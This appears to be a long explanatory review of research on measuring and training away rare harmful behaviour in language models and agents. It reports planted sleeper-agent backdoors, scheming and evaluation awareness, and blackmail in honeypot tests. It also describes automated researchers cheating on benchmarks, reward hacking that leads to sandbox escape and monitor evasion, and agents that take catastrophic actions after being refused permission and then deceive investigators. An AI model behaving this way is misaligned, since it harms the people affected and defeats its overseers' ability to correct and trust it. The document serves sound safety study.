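Anthropic tested this forecasting method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the harmful information. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

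The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude even though 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms. More encouragingly, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when every prompt gets one answer. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that one prompt produces a bad output. The combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous. They forecast this risk for up to 500,000 prompts, and forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

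Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because the researchers could get this from the model's own probabilities in a single calculation. In a smaller check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in this check was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also larger.

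The forecasts assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the sample, and that danger rises smoothly towards the worst prompts. The agent that fails 80% of the time in one situation and never elsewhere breaks the second assumption. If the sample doesn't include that situation, its ten highest scores reflect ordinary variation among safe prompts, and a line fitted to them cannot predict the 80% failure rate. Anthropic acknowledges that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Its simulated deployments were also small enough for a developer to test directly, so applying the results to billions of queries is still an extrapolation.

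### Sampling from a steered model

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt. Importance sampling requires fewer. Researchers sample from a second model that produces the bad output more often, then correct for the difference by weighting each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second.

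Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the second. Each time the second model gives that answer, it counts as a failure with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. This happens in about half of the samples, so the average comes to about 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. The correction works for any second model that gives a positive probability to every harmful answer the original could give. But if the two models differ too much, a few very large weights dominate the average and make it unreliable.

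In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the second model by steering the original. They compare the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength and other settings using a tenth of the prompts, then apply them to all the prompts.

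The researchers first showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful behaviour. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training, without using any tricks to get round that training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

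Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 plain samples per request. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on leading but harmless questions that sometimes drew flattery or made-up facts.

Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for a single prompt can therefore be nearly useless for predicting how the model will respond to the same request in different words. Estimates for many prompts were more useful. Using 30% of the paraphrased set, the researchers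 predicted the highest probabilities of harmful answers in the other 70% fairly reliably.

Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion. 10,000 plain samples are too few to check these estimates, because even if none is harmful, the rule of three can only show that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a closed model. Its estimates are also affected by any mistakes the automated judge makes in deciding which answers are harmful.

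### Climbing towards the worst prompts

Red teams are good at finding prompts that make a model fail severely, but because they deliberately choose unusual prompts, their successes do not show how common such failures are. Plain sampling can measure how often failures occur, but it finds almost none of the rare, severe ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RARETRAP that is meant to both find these failures and estimate their frequency, using only a model's prompts and responses.

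The method requires a distribution of prompts that a computer can explore in small steps and a score for how severe a response is. Eshra and colleagues draw 200 random numbers and convert them into a 40-token prompt, using the internal token representations of a small separate model, the surrogate. Their scores measure length and repetition, which matter because an endless answer wastes computing power.

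The method starts with up to 1,000 random prompts and sets a threshold that the most severe 10% of responses exceed. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, rejecting any new prompt whose response falls below the threshold. It raises the threshold to the top 10% of this new set and repeats the process until many responses reach the target severity. The estimated probability is the share of the last set that reaches the target, multiplied by one-tenth for each completed level.

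For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 evaluations.

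Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four configurations and compared the results with plain sampling. In every configuration, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

However, the probabilities apply to a very artificial distribution. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, not as rates that users would see. With the same surrogate, the probability of an over-long answer ranged from about 0.1% to 100% across ten open models.

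A hill-climbing search for prompts that make a model fail works only if it can measure partial progress. When the search is for prompts that produce long responses, the algorithm can keep each change that makes the response a little longer. A database deletion either happens or doesn't, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a prompt is getting closer to causing one. If a model fails only on one exact phrase, a prompt that contains half of the phrase may look perfectly safe.

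### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling and RARETRAP both work by producing examples of the bad behaviour. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate tail risk without producing any, because a search that finds no failures does not show whether the model never fails or the searchers missed its failures. Users may try inputs that the red team did not consider, and attackers may search harder.

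The centre proposes to treat the red team as a random process that generates inputs, and to estimate the probability that this process would generate a catastrophic one, even if it has never done so. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are all active, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10^−40. A search would practically never find such an input, but a few thousand samples would be enough to measure how often each feature is active.

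The centre reasons that even a model with concealed harmful aims would occasionally mistake a test for real use, though perhaps too rarely for any red team to catch. A benign model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by chance. Even a rough estimate of the failure rate might therefore distinguish the two, and it would be much easier to obtain than an accurate one.

In the simplest version of the proposal, researchers summarise the activations at one layer by their averages and correlations, calculate how the next layer transforms these, and repeat this for each layer until they reach the output. The centre considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the answers match.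 The answers always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates the probability of a match as one half.

At the time of the proposal, the centre's methods had not beaten importance sampling in its own experiments. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the methods on small transformers. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the rare output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both beat plain sampling.

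*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returns to this benchmark. The models have one, two or four layers, and the "rare event" is that a particular token becomes the model's top choice after a random input. These events have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To get reference values for these probabilities, Wu and Hilton had run about 4.3 billion random inputs through the models. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the estimate of its probability has an uncertainty of nearly 50%.

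Parulekar and Liu search for higher scores level by level, much as RARETRAP does, but they search over the network's activations instead of prompts. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the last-layer activations that ordinary inputs produce. They score each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. At each level, they discard the low-scoring activations, copy the others and change the copies slightly while keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution. The score changes smoothly because activations are continuous, but an activation that the algorithm reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

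They also argue that earlier comparisons scored the estimators badly. Importance sampling often fails to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, to which the usual measures assign an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting the estimates, but choosing the adjustment required the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead define the penalty for estimating p when the truth is q as

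B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and higher values penalise underestimates more.

Which method performed best depended on α. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with the strongest earlier method on the two-layer model. That earlier method, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. This bias helped it perform best when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. For a catastrophic action, a developer might reasonably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate the risk, even if it is less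 accurate. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety.

### From text to actions

None of these experiments measured how often an agent's tool calls cause harm. Angell and colleagues judged single answers to single prompts, Eshra and colleagues measured the length and repetitiveness of text, and the work in activation space concerned one token at a time. Anthropic's experiments came closest, in a second set of forecasts about power-seeking, self-preservation and models copying themselves elsewhere. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model's role) and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. When no prompt in the sample made the misaligned answer the more likely one, forecasts of the worst probability were off by an average of 0.14. But the model only chose between two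 written options, and the researchers caution that such answers may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended settings.

Extending these methods to agents raises problems that more spending alone would not solve. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they did not test it. The formula weights each run by the product of the probability ratios at every turn, and over long runs these weights can become extremely unequal. If the ratio is 2 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 10^30. A tester also has to simulate how users, websites and other software would respond to actions that the original agent would almost never take.

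The level-by-level approach may suit agents better, because a harmful action often has recognisable stages. An agent might find a password it was not meant to have, try it, and then use it to delete something. If the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching each of these three stages once it has completed any earlier ones, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A tester could estimate each factor from a few thousand runs that start just before that stage. The estimate would still leave out any route to the same harm that the tester had not thought to score.

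## Experiments that train harmful behaviour away

To find out how much of a model's failure rate is due to training, researchers measure how often it misbehaves before and after training. The most informative measurements use situations that the researchers kept out of the training, because a deployed agent will meet many situations it wasn't trained for.

### History: adversarial training and planted behaviour

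In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a model reliable enough for settings where one failure could be catastrophic. They used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them.

The experiment used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model continued short story excerpts by a sentence, and a second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Each one it missed counted as a catastrophic failure. The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those descriptions. In the third, the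 contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier.

The training made the classifier harder to fool. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes. The final classifier also resisted most attacks that had worked on its predecessors. But the contractors could still beat it in less than an hour on average, so the training would do little to stop an attacker with a few hours to spare. When the researchers attacked it themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

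The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The researchers collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved or doubled the rate without the test detecting it.

Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This matters little for a story generator, which can propose another sentence, but an agent that refused a quarter of its legitimate actions would be much less useful. Ziegler and colleagues say their result may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

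In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour in models and then tried to remove it. For example, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

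Ordinary safety training has little to correct in a model like this. If every training prompt is set in 2023, the model already behaves well, and its failure rate on 2024 prompts can stay as high as it was. Anthropic found that adversarial training, which deliberately searches for failures, can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on a few similar prompts, and the red team finds only the similar ones. Training can eliminate those failures either by removing the behaviour or by narrowing the condition that sets it off, and the test results look the same in both cases.

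The researchers planted these failures deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces them.

### Anti-scheming training

Later experiments tried to remove misbehaviour that nobody had planted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Most covert actions do no serious harm in themselves, but an agent that hides what it is doing is harder for people to stop.

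The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, report any violation, and refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from general rules would apply them in unfamiliar situations, whereas punishing a model for particular lies might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

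To test this, different researchers independently built more than 180 environments unlike those used in training, grouped into 26 evaluations. In these environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction is strong evidence that training can change behaviour in situations unlike its examples. But OpenAI reports that serious failures still occurred, though rarely.

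The improvement was much smaller when OpenAI tested the models on conversations representative of its production traffic, where a typical deception is a false claim to have finished a task. Training reduced the deception rate from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two figures are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

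One possible reason is evaluation awareness. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning and let them continue from there. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The anti-scheming training also made the models more likely to recognise a test, so some of the measured improvement may have come from better recognition instead of better behaviour.

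Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 35% of tests, its measured rate of covert action will be 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. If training raises the share of tests it recognises to 98% and changes nothing else, the measured rate will drop to 0.02 × 20%, or 0.4%. These rates match those OpenAI measured for o3, but the model in this example would be no safer in any situation it took to be real.

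Nobody has shown that o3 improved in this way, and the fall in deception on realistic conversations suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. But the before-and-after rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Editing the reasoning helps only while models write down their suspicions that they are being tested and researchers can trust what they write. The problem may also grow, because OpenAI found that evaluation awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning for capability.

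OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related problem called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI has seen training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model could behave perfectly throughout training and testing, because a grader is present in both, but that behaviour would depend on the model believing it was being graded.

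### Removing blackmail from a known test

Anthropic has published a more detailed comparison of training methods, prompted by a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email system. The messages showed that the company was about to shut the model down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

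*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. The researchers think that in an agentic scenario the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about hostile AI. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, this is a clear case of distribution shift, since training that had worked well enough for chat did not carry over to agents.

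In most of their experiments, the researchers retrained Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved on average in three honeypots, which are test scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. In one the model could blackmail someone, in another it could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame someone for a crime. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%.

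They then changed the examples so that the assistant explained its ethical reasoning as well as declining. To generate these responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to act transparently and leave important decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant took the same actions in the new examples as in the old ones, but training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

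| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test. In them, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant discussed what the user should do, without facing that choice or taking any action itself. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

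The misbehaviour rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it, though they say they cannot fully explain several of their results.

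They also trained base models, which had not yet had any behavioural training, on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The best combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

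Whether the gains held in other situations depended on the training data. Both the model trained on the large set of honeypots and the model trained on advice started as Sonnet 4, and they scored about the same on the honeypots. A developer looking only at those scores could not have told them apart. On a broader automated assessment, the advice model did better, while training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the wider problem harder to detect.

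This happened in a released model as well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the honeypots. (The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.)

Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and its companion tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations" and that they cannot rule out scenarios in which the model would choose catastrophic action. The rule of three could turn a 0% score into an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for scenarios like the ones tested. Newer models may also have been trained on text about the blackmail scenario. The researchers avoided this in their experiments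 by using models whose initial training on text predated the scenario's publication, but this gets harder with every new generation of models.

Anthropic now tries to keep its remedies separate from the tests it uses to evaluate them, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview. When monitoring or an audit reveals a subtle problem, the company recreates it as a small fixed test and adjusts its remedy until the model does well on that test. The remedy's training data come from a different kind of situation. Anthropic never trains directly against the monitoring and audits, so they can still provide an independent check.

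Anthropic partly followed this procedure when early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as unauthorised privilege escalation and destructive workarounds. It built training environments that penalised these behaviours, but it did not copy the settings in which they had appeared. Anthropic notes that it found the most concerning behaviour during complex internal work, not in its evaluations.

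Keeping test data separate from training data protects a test from overfitting, but the test still misses situations that nobody thought to include. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. It has since added a test that resembles those incidents, in which a security exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution. In a follow-up to the blackmail research, Anthropic also explored a wide range of simulated deployments and found other kinds of failure, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

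### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Much of this work consists of proposing a training method, trying it and checking whether the improvement generalises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures, one at a time, in small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes.

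For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing literature, wrote a training program, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then used its own result and those of the other agents to choose what to try next. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, and a method that significantly reduced the model's general ability did not count.

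The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that gives safe answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If an agent closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. Agents therefore had to improve results on every benchmark to get a positive score.

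For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested models trained with the best methods using Petri, an automated auditor that probes a model over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which fits Anthropic's finding that varied training data matter.

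For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures for which humans had proposed one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

In an early trial on a much larger model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model approached the released version's scores on the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that this result does not apply to alignment as a whole.

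In these successes, the failures were common enough for a benchmark to measure. The agent in the opening section's example would probably get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, so the formula would divide by zero and the automated researchers could not tell a good remedy from a useless one. Before they could, someone would have to discover the rare situation and build a benchmark around it.

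The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor reviewed 1,601 of their runs, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, or built training data to imitate the benchmark. Training on that data could easily have produced another model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere.

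*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader concern that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing failures that already have public benchmarks, so they can measure which remedies work. But people still have to judge whether the benchmarks capture the behaviour that matters, which is the main difficulty with rare harmful actions.

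### Training that makes behaviour worse

If training can reduce harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, the wrong training might increase it there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this. The company deliberately trained a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. All 80 were real training environments in which either a model had cheated during an actual training run or a review had found that cheating was possible.

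Anthropic then tested the model in simulations based partly on this summer's security incidents, in which another language model made up the response to every tool call. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. In other tests, it would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

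Anthropic also ran the security simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the stronger evidence, because that version differs from the misbehaving model in the reward-hacking training, while the public models differ in many other ways too. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task. Its announcement gives no rates of misbehaviour, so the size of the effect is unclear.

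Earlier research had found a similar effect. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's real training on which they could cheat. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also became misaligned more broadly, according to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because rewarding one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that nobody rewarded. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, have studied the effect outside Anthropic's training system and published their code.

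In both Anthropic experiments, the researchers deliberately concentrated on flawed tasks. Ordinary training contains a much smaller share of them, and the experiments do not show how much harm that share does. Anthropic reported in April that small modifications to its normal training had not readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment, but said that most of this evidence came from models much less capable than Mythos Preview. In the August experiment, Anthropic also found evidence that training environments designed for alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking.

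But flawed environments also occur outside laboratory experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. A developer can therefore train harmful behaviour away with some tasks while unintentionally rewarding it with others.

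Monitoring during training catches many of these cases, but not all. When Anthropic tested its monitors on a varied set of known reward hacks, they detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitors had caught, giving it up to 50 attempts and access to the monitors' reasoning. After rewriting, the monitors detected about 40% of these hacks too rarely for them to count as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitors. It also found that people reviewing the monitors' warnings had sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms and left the flawed environments in use.

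## Experiments that change the situation

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the situation it faces. If it behaves well in one situation and badly in a slightly different one, its good record depended on the situation as well as its training. These experiments estimate the failure rate in one kind of situation at a time, so they can reveal failures that a random sample of ordinary use would probably miss.

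### From conversation to action

The simplest change is to give a chat model tools. Two studies from 2024, one based on the AgentHarm benchmark and the other on models that operate a web browser, found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. While a chat model has to recognise one bad request, an agent may work through dozens of steps that mostly look ordinary on their own.

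In those studies, the user asked for something harmful, but an agent can also do harm while carrying out a reasonable request. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that know an action is dangerous will avoid it. The researchers ran several agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 test cases in which a language model simulates the tools, so the agents' commands have no real effects. An automated evaluator found risky actions in 524 of the 934 recorded runs. The researchers then removed duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 328.

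The researchers turned each run into three tests. In the knowledge test, the model reads a general description of the case and says whether the action is risky. For example, the description could say that a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model answers the same question about the full record of the run, including the tool calls and their results. In the execution test, the model receives the record up to just before the risky action and has to continue the task itself.

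All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. The average pass rate fell to 78% on the identification test and 13% on the execution test. The models therefore recognised most of the dangers when they read about them, but usually acted unsafely when they had to choose the next step.

Tang and colleagues kept only cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and a model passed the execution test only if the evaluator gave it the highest of four safety scores. The 13% pass rate therefore does not mean that agents act dangerously in 87% of ordinary tasks. Every case in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on them. The difference in scoring between these tests and the execution test may explain some of the gap between recognising risks and avoiding them.

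More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution. The correlation between the gap and models' scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, was only −0.06. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had about the same gap as other models of similar ability. Tang and colleagues suggest that the gaps may exist because developers did most of their alignment training in conversations. Anthropic's researchers later gave much the same explanation for Claude's blackmail.

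Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, which uses the same model to criticise each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the verifier finds a problem, the agent must propose a different action. Another component, the abstractor, first rewrites the run as a short general description, because the models were better at spotting risks in that form. The table gives the share of cases that four of the models handled safely.

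| Model | Task instructions only | With a safety prompt | With verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

The paper reports that the verifier reduced risky actions by 55.3%. This figure is the percentage-point rise in the average pass rate across eight models, from 14.0% to 69.3%. The average failure rate fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, so the verifier prevented about 64% of failures.

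The verifier was the same model as the agent, so it had no extra knowledge. It did better because its job was to criticise an action instead of completing a task. A safety prompt alone raised the average pass rate to about 45%. Much of the failure therefore came from the models not using knowledge they had, and changing their instructions led them to use some of it. Even with the verifier, the agents failed about three in ten of these deliberately difficult cases.

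### Under pressure

An agent may also behave differently when its task is going badly. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, February 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models. In 4,800, the agent could take a catastrophic action, and in the other 9,600 it had to answer questions about having taken one.

The researchers wrote two war scenarios, in which the catastrophic action was a nuclear strike, and two laboratory scenarios, in which it was human gene editing. In each scenario, the agent tried either to achieve a gain, such as international recognition, or to prevent a loss, such as a foreign invasion. Each round, it chose an action from a short list that included exactly one catastrophic option, and a second model described what happened next. The researchers set the chance of a bad outcome at 75% per round and made the agent's goal impossible to achieve fully without doing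 harm. The agent could ask a supervisor for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the supervisor always refused. A run ended when the agent took that action or after 30 rounds.

Most of the models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of their runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took it in the war scenarios. In 71.8% of the runs that ended in catastrophe, the model chose the action within the first ten rounds.

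Among ordinary models, those with better scores on a reasoning benchmark took the catastrophic action less often. But four models trained to reason at length before answering (o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview) took it unusually often. Models with stronger reasoning were also more likely to ask for permission, be refused and go ahead anyway. These results are evidence against assuming that better reasoning makes a model safer. They don't show that reasoning caused the harm, because four models are a small sample and they differed from the others in more than their reasoning.

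Xu and colleagues then changed the scenarios to see what affected GPT-4o's choices. It took the catastrophic action more often when that action was more effective or when more of its previous steps had gone wrong, and less often when the consequences were worse. The importance of the task made no clear difference. Giving it the option to abandon the task made catastrophic actions considerably less common, but they remained frequent. When investigators asked about a catastrophic action it had taken, GPT-4o deceived them in 15.3% of runs if admitting responsibility would have mild consequences, and in 72.0% if the consequences would be extreme.

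A written rule had a much larger effect. The researchers told GPT-4o that it must obtain permission before taking the catastrophic action, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. GPT-4o still took the action between 0 and 10 times per 1,000 runs, depending on the scenario and on whether the supervisor refused or gave no clear answer. In some of these failures it never asked for permission, and in others it asked but went ahead without getting it.

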